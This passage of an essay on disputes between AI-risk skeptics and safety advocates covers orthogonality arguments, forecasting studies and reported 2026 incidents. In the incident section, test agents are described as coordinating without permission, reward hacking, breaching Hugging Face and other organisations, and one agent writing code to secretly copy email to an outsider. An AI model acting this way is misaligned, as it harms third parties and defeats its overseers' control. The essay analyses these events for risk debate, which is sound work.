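The distinction between capability and power is also sound, but capability can often be turned into power. Someone who is good enough at fraud can start with no money and get it from others. An AI that could earn or steal money could pay people to do things for it, and the staff of a chip factory rarely know who is behind an order. In many cases it wouldn't need to take power, because companies are already giving AI systems access to their email, code and customers.

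Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, complains that people propose switching the machines off "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". He is right that a machine with a reason to prevent shutdown might try to. Operators also have to notice that something is wrong and know where the machine is running before they can switch it off.

Pinker admits that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful, tamper-proof computer, and his simple solution is "Don't build one." Many safety advocates would like AI companies to take this advice. But no company plans to build such a computer, and a company might not know how close it had come to building one.

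### Harm without understanding

Some critics think machines can't threaten us because they don't understand anything. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument that computers lack understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person follows the rules to assemble replies that look like a native speaker's. The person doesn't understand a word, and Searle concluded that a computer following a program doesn't either. Bender makes a related argument that language models learn from the form of text and have no access to its meaning.

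Suppose both of them are right. If someone passes in a question about how to make a nerve gas, and the rulebook produces a correct answer, the person in the room won't know what it means, but the gas will still kill people. Bostrom takes this view in an endnote that Müller and Cannon quote. He thinks a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning that its thoughts would really be about things, but he says this "seems irrelevant" to his concerns.

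That reply also works for machines with aims of their own, as long as "aim" describes how the machine behaves. A chess program may not understand what winning is, but it will still find a way past most defences of your king.

The argument from understanding is stronger as a prediction about what machines will be unable to do. In 2018, Pinker described an AI system that captioned a picture of an impending plane crash "An airplane is parked on the tarmac", and game-playing programs that could fail after a slight change in the scoring rules. A machine with such limits would be bad at plotting against people. But this prediction is about competence, which we can test without deciding what understanding is, and AI systems have since become much better at unfamiliar games. Poor understanding can also make a machine more dangerous, for example if someone relies on it to run an airport.

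### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon's objection is of a different kind. They think the usual argument for existential risk has two true premises that don't fit together:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

An argument can go wrong in this way when a word changes meaning. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that there are no dark feathers. Müller and Cannon say that the first premise is about *general intelligence*, which is like ours but greater and includes the ability to think about what our goals should be. The second is about *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill in achieving a goal the system already has.

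They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. A person raised to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up. A machine far better than us at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than any human and threatens nobody, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that things beyond the board affect whether it wins. Müller and Cannon imagine a much more powerful version that thinks, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and decides to rob a bank so it can bribe its opponent. They ask why a system that can think that far beyond the game would never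 think that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they find such a limit arbitrary.

In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one of them invited readers of LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, to look for mistakes. The mathematician Häggström (2021) published a detailed reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals but thinks it would rarely change them.

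Häggström's example is the paperclip machine. Suppose it considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, and protecting ecosystems would produce fewer, so it doesn't switch. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the machine took up conservation, and offered it 10^17 paperclips for agreeing, the machine would agree, but it would do so for the sake of paperclips. He concludes that all intelligence is instrumental, so the argument uses "intelligence" in only one sense.

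He also answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, arguing that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't believe it. Similarly, the Go program could consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the statement is false, and the program would reject it *because* it was intelligent.

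This answers the charge that the argument is invalid, because both premises can use the same idea of skill at achieving goals in a wide range of situations. It is harder to say whether the second premise is true. Häggström's machine has one fixed goal by which it judges everything else, and he admits that assuming such goals are possible is partly circular. He also doubts whether people have final goals. We change our minds about what matters after an argument, an illness or a new friendship, without first checking that the change serves our old aims. AI systems trained on human writing might be more like us than like the paperclip machine.

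Even so, Müller and Cannon need to show both that a machine's goals could change and that the new goals would be good for us. Their own paper gives some reason to doubt the second claim, since they think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might come to accept that view.

Häggström says reflection would make a machine good only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and anyone who discovered it would act on it. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is skeptical of it. Even if all three conditions held, they might not save us. Bostrom has pointed out that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might convert all matter, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

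Because nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, Häggström says it should lower our estimate of the risk without reducing it to zero. For example, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 10 percent, and who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the Tall Order is true and protects us, should lower their estimate to 8 percent.

But this calculation needs a starting figure, and the orthogonality thesis can't supply one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes advocates for moving from the modest claim that intelligent machines *could* have hostile goals to the suggestion that they probably will. The criticism is fair, at least of anyone who treats the thesis as the whole case. A risk greater than zero could still be one in a billion. Häggström puts the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but he gives his reasons in a book, not in this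 reply. To estimate how likely hostile or reckless goals are, we need evidence about the systems that developers train.

### The incidents of 2026

Some evidence came from OpenAI's tests of AI agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. In July 2026, agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

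OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The attacking agents gained full control over what ran on several of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reported the breach on July 16. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity inside its own systems until July 19, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

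Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately or a single agent had launched some helpers. She was astonished to find that so many separate agents had formed large teams.

Anthropic's models had done similar things on a smaller scale. On July 30, the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

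These models could do unauthorised harm whether or not they were AGI. People can agree about what happened to Hugging Face's servers even if some think AGI arrived years ago and others think the term is meaningless.

The attack is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can do harm only as a tool. OpenAI said that without proper safeguards, agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". LeCun and Zador could reply that people were still to blame, and in a sense they were. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress, whom TechCentral.ie quotes, said that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by giving the models roughly 200 impossible tasks. But LeCun and Zador also said that the robots would remain under our command, and these agents acted outside human command for several days.

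The incident is also awkward for Pinker's brain-in-a-vat argument, since the agents got out without any human's cooperation. It doesn't contradict what he and LeCun say about the drive to dominate, because there is no sign that the agents had one. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), in which Narayanan and Kapoor revise their earlier views, says the agents broke in to find out how the test was being graded. That makes the incident a fairly good example of what Omohundro described, because an ordinary goal, doing well on a test, led the agents to steal access and take over other people's computers.

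The match isn't perfect, because Patel wrote that some of the agents "sacrificed" themselves for the rest, which is the opposite of self-preservation. But if several agents are pursuing the same result, the argument implies they have a reason to keep the *project* going, and losing one agent may help with that.

### Words like "want" and "sacrifice"

Several critics objected to Patel's account. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, criticizes him for writing about "civilizations" and the agents' frustration and deaths, and for comparing one agent to Alexander the Great. She says there's no evidence that an agent that wrote the word "sacrifice" felt anything or understood what death is. She prefers OpenAI's explanation that the agents were extremely persistent, communicated without permission, and engaged in *reward hacking* (getting a high score in a way the designers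 didn't intend). Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* similarly says the agents were merely pursuing the goal they had been given and were neither ambitious nor loyal.

Olson and Mint may well be right about the agents' inner lives. But safety advocates have worried all along about agents "merely pursuing the goal they had been given". Without using words like "want" and "feel", both sides can agree that the agents kept working towards a high score by means their operators had forbidden. Olson does not think the incident was harmless, either. She blames OpenAI for inadequate safeguards and says it had spotted warning signs months earlier.

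Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, thinks that how we describe an AI attack affects what we do about it. Bengio had called the attack a wake-up call and said that AI agents were willing to cheat and deceive. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Dignum answers that such behaviour is evidence about the developer's precautions, "not about an emergent will by the software". She argues that if we say the model "chose" to attack, we will look for a technical cure and treat such incidents as inevitable, whereas if we say the company failed to contain it, we will ask for compulsory testing, incident reports and liability.

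She is right that a company shouldn't be able to blame its software. But these remedies are compatible. When a dog bites a postman, we hold the owner responsible, and we also want to know whether the dog is likely to bite again. Bengio is predicting behaviour when he says such attacks will become more common if companies carry on as they are, and he could be right whoever is to blame.

### How far this is from a catastrophe

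The attacks of 2026 did limited damage. They took place in computer systems, and none of the accounts mentions deaths. The agents were trying to get a better score, not lasting control of anything, and their operators eventually stopped them. An agent that can break into a server may be unable to make a pathogen, keep itself supplied with electricity, or stay hidden from people who are looking for it. We also can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe from a few incidents that fell short of one.

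The phrase "loss of control" can hide this gap. Russell told an audience in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily happen in financial markets too. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI was in that situation for a while in July. Safety advocates mainly fear a permanent loss of control, and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reasonably asks how far the incidents support the stronger claim that this could happen.

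Narayanan and Kapoor see only a little support for it. They admit that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still testing a system, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first mistake weakens Pinker's argument that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI the means to do harm without proper checks. OpenAI didn't give its agents unlimited power, but according to AI as Normal Technology, it failed to use well-known methods that would have prevented the attack.

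They still reject the idea that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They think safety advocates assume that such agents bring an endless list of dangers. They think it is more sensible to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and build defences against each. They would put extra money into *control* (restricting and monitoring a system from outside) before *alignment* (changing the system so that it is less inclined to do harm). AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an earlier response to the two of them, denies that control is enough without alignment, and that we can class some risks as "speculative" and give them low priority.

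The incidents give each side some support. Better control would apparently have stopped the July attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But their approach works only against dangers that somebody has anticipated, and they say they had neglected the setting in which this one arose. Even afterwards, OpenAI can't always explain its agents' behaviour. In November, it disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, but never ran them. The company suspected that this was a side effect of training the model to resist manipulation, but said it was uncertain.

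The two sides also expect different things to happen next. Narayanan and Kapoor think the incidents fit their view that AI's dangers grow gradually and in public. The agents were caught while they were still "far from causing serious harm and incompetent at hiding their traces", and the public reaction was fierce. Cotra calls the same attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If agents get better at hiding faster than companies get better at watching them, the number of known incidents could fall while the danger grows, so a year with few known incidents would not show who was right. Outside investigators could learn more by searching the records of tests that seemed to go well to see how much the companies had missed.

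## What skeptics and safety advocates still dispute once the term AGI is removed

It is possible to describe what happened to Hugging Face without the term "AGI", and several safety advocates have long made their whole case without it. Their arguments can be used to test whether a skeptic objects only to the term, because such an objection should not apply to an argument that doesn't use it.

### The risk argument in other words

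Holden Karnofsky, who helped to make AI risk a priority for the funder Open Philanthropy, prefers to talk about *transformative AI*. As Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it, this is AI that brings about a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, so he adds three more concrete descriptions, any one of which is enough:

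- AI that could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that goes on to cause such a change.
- AI that could do the work of most full-time jobs, or of jobs that earn more than half of the world's wages, for about what it costs to employ people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI technology that causes such a change itself.

Only the second is close to AGI. A system that sifted everyone's messages for a dictatorship could change history even if it couldn't do most other tasks. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly objects that terms like "AGI" and "human-level AI" imply we should mostly worry about systems that are humanlike or very general.

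But "transformative" also has problems. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some people use it for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others mean changes as drastic as the industrial revolution. The term also describes a machine by its effects, which depend on how quickly people adopt it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the machine by its abilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he is concerned with systems that have three properties:

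- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* They make plans to achieve objectives, and carry them out, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models show fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A system could have all three properties and know nothing about chemistry or music. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a different third property, that the system knows it is an AI and can tell whether it is in training or in use. This matters for testing because a system that understands power but can't recognise a test might misbehave during one and get caught, while a system that can recognise a test could behave well until it was over.

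Other advocates avoid the term AGI but still describe a general system. Bostrom, as quoted by Karnofsky, defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", which is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that he prefers the phrase "powerful AI", but he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Someone who thinks nothing could be that general would have the same objection to either phrase.

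Carlsmith's properties avoid this problem, so we can use them to restate the safety advocates' argument:

1. People can build AI systems with Carlsmith's three properties.
2. They may do so within about ten years.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes do but still look worth using.
4. People may use such systems, or much narrower ones, to do great harm.
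5. Unintended power-seeking could grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

The third and fifth are close to Carlsmith's own wording. Between them he puts a milestone that would be fairly easy to recognise, power-seeking systems causing more than $1 trillion of damage. The fourth isn't part of his argument, but misuse was half of the original premise about harm.

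### Putting the premises to the skeptics

The table below shows where some well-known skeptics stand. It relies on what they have written, signed or said on record, not on their opponents' accounts of their views. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 positions come from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), an essay they wrote with some of those opponents.

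| Restated premise | LeCun | Marcus | Gebru and Torres | Hanna and Bender | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | Accepts (2026) | No statement found | No statement found | No statement found | Accept for most cognitive tasks (2025) |
| 2. Within ten years | Says human-level AI is years away (2026) | Rejects the premise that AGI is close (2025) | No statement found | Say AGI is no imminent technology (2025) | Reject for "strong AGI" (2025) |
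| 3. Unintended power-seeking | Rejects (2019) | No statement found | Say AGI can't be properly tested for safety (2024) | Scorn the fear (2025) | Accept that AI will stay misaligned (2025) |
| 4. Misuse | Accepts (2019) | Accepts, as a co-author (2025) | No statement found | No statement found | Accept (2026) |
| 5. Permanent loss of control | Rejects (2019) | No statement found | No statement found | Scorn the fear (2025) | Deny that a rogue agent is enough (2026) |

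A missing statement doesn't imply agreement, but it does mean that *The Myth of AGI*, for example, can't be cited as an argument that such machines are impossible. Marcus's entry on misuse refers to the "Pandemic AI" in the paper he wrote with Hendrycks and others.

The statements about timing are the hardest to apply to Carlsmith's systems, because they are about AGI or human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to do many jobs better than the best AI for at least 50 years. That could be true even if an AI can already break into computers better than almost anyone, since hacking is only one job. They have admitted that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

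**The dispute about whether such machines are possible** largely disappears. Most objections to this premise were to the word "general", which it no longer contains. LeCun accepts more than the premise requires, since he expects machines to match people in all domains one day. He and his co-authors also want AI that can model the world and make plans, so it would have agentic planning by design. If it modeled people and institutions reasonably well, it would probably have strategic awareness too.

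Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they may well also believe in transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it, while expecting it to arrive gradually. His definition uses the industrial revolution as its standard. In the Asterisk essay, they expect that machines may eventually take over most mental work, much as they took over most physical work after that revolution.

Some of the dispute remains without the term. Landgrebe and Smith would presumably still deny that a machine could plan its way to power in a society, because they think no program can model such complex systems well enough. Rewording the premise can't settle this, since their claim is about mathematics and engineering.

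**The dispute about unintended power-seeking** hardly changes when we remove the term AGI. LeCun and Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, and that it can serve whatever goals we set for it. Carlsmith's premise is compatible with the first claim because it compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. Suppose a company trains an agent to increase sales. One version never uses access it wasn't given. Another does so once in 10,000 tasks, when it would help to close a deal. A trial of 500 tasks has about a 95 percent chance of missing the difference, and the second version may even sell more. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will use access it wasn't given about 100 times daily.

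To reject the premise, LeCun has to show that developers can reliably produce the first version, or at least notice when they have produced the second. Saying that we set the goals assumes that they can. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, and in the Asterisk essay they agree that on the current path AI systems will continue to be misaligned (to act against their developers' values and expectations), "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations". They doubt that this would end in a permanent loss of control, because they expect people to keep such systems from getting enough power to cause one. So these skeptics disagree with each other about this premise, as well as with the safety advocates.

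### Forecasters who agreed about the machine

The best evidence of what the two sides still dispute comes from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well.

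The researchers paid the skeptics and the concerned participants to read, make forecasts, debate in a private forum and talk one to one on video, usually with a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In the calls, each person had to summarise the other's view, and the pair looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

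The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

After the debate, the concerned group's estimate was still about 170 times as high as the skeptics'. The two estimates had moved slightly closer, but little of that change came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

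The two groups weren't talking past each other. Each could summarise the other's best arguments in much the way the other side would have put them. They also agreed about the machine. The study defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The skeptics gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, slightly more than the concerned group did. A separate set of forecasts shows where they parted:

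| By 2100 | Concerned group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 88% | 90% |
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse of AI causes a large drop in human well-being | 2% | 4% |

The groups differ by a factor of about 17 on extinction through misuse and by a factor of 600 on intentional extinction by AI. The public skeptics show roughly the same pattern, since several accept the danger of misuse and their explicit rejections mostly concern machines that act for themselves.

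The difficulty of killing every last person does not explain most of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group. The researchers also asked for the chance that, at some point before 2100, AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within five years. The concerned group said 32 percent and the skeptics said 1 percent.

### The questions that might have closed the gap

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have an answer by 2030, and scored each question by how much its answer should be expected to reduce disagreement.

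The best question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median skeptic thought there was a 1 percent chance of this, and the median concerned participant 25 percent. We can see how the score works from one pair of participants, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 percent and Yael put it at 22.9 percent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR finds these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5 percent and Blake's will barely move, so the gap will grow to about 30.3 points. If METR doesn't find them, Yael's will fall to 19.4 percent and the gap will shrink to 19.2. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22 percent chance that METR will find them, so the expected gap is

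0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6

The remaining gap is only about one point smaller than before. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the question removes about 5 percent of the disagreement, mainly because the concerned group would worry less if METR did not find these abilities. If METR did find them, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent, but skeptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

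The attack on Hugging Face bears on part of this question because the agents acquired other people's computing resources. But their operators stopped them, so the attack doesn't show that the agents could avoid a deliberate shutdown.

Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. Whether AI raises American economic growth by 2030, for example, would make no difference to the median participant in either group. The groups disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070 (43 percent against 2 percent), but participants also disagreed about what such growth would mean for risk. Ten thought it would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk because it might show that people had learned to control very capable AI, and four thought it made no difference.

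Another question, whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk, would probably have widened the disagreement. The result mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it wouldn't change their forecast at all. The skeptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would change their minds, so each group was looking to people it already trusted.

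Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to longer-term expectations. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The two groups gave fairly similar chances (40 and 30 percent) that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the skeptics expected it to be spread over the centuries.

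They also disagreed about the goals advanced AI systems would have. One skeptic thought a superior machine would be no more likely to hunt down every human than people are to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. A concerned participant replied that somebody will eventually give a very capable system a goal without limits, and that safe systems will help only if they can stop it. This disagreement came from how each group weighed evidence. The skeptics gave little weight to arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

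The study was small, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the results don't show how common either view is. The forecasts also date from 2023. Most of the skeptics were professional-standard forecasters rather than AI-ethics critics, so Hanna or Gebru might answer differently. But the study shows that a huge disagreement about danger can persist even when people share a definition, expect the machine to be built and understand each other's arguments.

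Some skeptics would also dislike the label. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance that AI kills 60 percent of humanity as to a 25 percent chance.

### What two opposing camps wrote together

Public opponents have tried something similar. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. AI Futures Project, which sides with *AI 2027*, accused them of treating superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", a phrase that conflates an objection to the concept with a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, in turn explained why it was hard to find a middle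 ground.

In November 2025, the two sides published the Asterisk essay. Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together, wrote the first draft. The two sides kept the disputed term AGI but agreed to define *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. They say different uses of the term AGI had caused "substantial confusion".

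Once they had a definition of strong AGI, the skeptics and safety advocates agreed on a lot. They expect AI to be a normal technology that spreads gradually until strong AGI arrives. They also agree that things will not be normal if it arrives and people deploy it within ten years. They think it probably won't arrive before 2029, and that even at the end of that year an AI might fail to book a flight to Paris reliably. Three of them had spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for a strong disagreement about the near future, and were surprised not to find one.

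They also agreed on policy, saying that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and that nobody should let current systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted governments to watch for any company making rapid progress in secret. Readers who know Narayanan and Kapoor only as skeptics may not expect them to endorse these positions.

The remaining disagreements are mostly about what happens later:

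| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Not soon | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 |
| Can a company build it in the lab? | No, it needs slow feedback from use in the real world | Probably, once AI automates AI research |
| Will AI that improves itself make very rapid progress? | A lack of real-world data could hold it back | Yes |
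| Will outside controls be enough? | They will help to manage AI's effects | Not for strong AGI, as AI becomes increasingly superhuman |

Two of these answers depend on what kind of property AGI is. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a joint property of a system and its environment, while their opponents treat it as a property of the system. From their view, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that no lab will produce strong AGI just by making language models bigger. That prediction could turn out to be false whichever usage we prefer, so the dispute is about more than words.

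The two sides expected much the same of the next few years, so many events can't show which is right. Both thought AI might reach expert scores on most existing tests, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. The high scores of 2026 therefore support neither side. They also agreed that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and couldn't work on its own for long. Both seem to have been wrong about that, since agents attacked another company over several days.

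A better question, suggested by a reader of the Asterisk essay, is whether an AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If it could, the slow feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on would matter much less. If AI still needed thousands of examples of each new kind of work in 2030, the dates in *AI 2027* would look much too early. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI succeeds in repeatedly improving itself.

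### Does the word itself do harm?

AI-ethics critics could object that removing the term ignores the effects of using it. AI Now says that "AGI" became central to companies' marketing, and Hanna and Bender think people use it to paper over social problems. If using the term helps companies attract money and excuse their conduct, arguing about it matters even if both sides agree about every machine.

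Critics of the term "AGI" are right that a dispute over a word can matter. But their objection combines claims about cause and effect with a judgement about what people should do. They claim that the word brings in investment that a plainer description of the same plans would not, and that companies escape scrutiny because they talk about AGI. Whether people should give up the word depends partly on whether those claims are true and partly on values.

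The claim about money is easy to test. Researchers could give two groups of investors the same business plan, one promising "AGI" and the other "software that can do most office work", and see which group offers more. If the offers were about the same, that would suggest the promise attracts the money, not the word. There is weak evidence for this already. Altman's 2026 statement of principles uses "AGI" far less than OpenAI's 2018 charter did, which would be strange if the company's funding depended on the word. But the company was already famous by then and could have found another word with the same appeal.

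The claim about excuses looks stronger. Eric Schmidt, for example, has said that AGI will solve climate change. Without the term, he would have to say that we can ignore AI's carbon emissions because a machine that doesn't exist yet will discover a remedy that is still unknown, and governments will then adopt it. The argument is just as bad with the term, but the term makes its assumptions harder to see. Still, a few examples like this don't show how often the excuse works. For that, we would need cases in which officials dropped or weakened a rule because they expected AGI.

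The word "AGI" might also do harm that should concern safety advocates. If *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* is right about what the term implies, the term could lead governments to prepare for a humanlike machine and neglect a narrow one that designs poisons or runs a police state. This is also a factual claim, and researchers could test it by comparing what officials fund with the dangers that don't require generality.

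Even if the critics are right about all of this, none of the restated premises becomes less likely. One may become more likely, because if talk of AGI brings in money that speeds up research, dangerous systems will probably arrive sooner. Critics who say the term drives the industry forward have therefore given safety advocates a reason to worry, and perhaps a reason to stop using the term.
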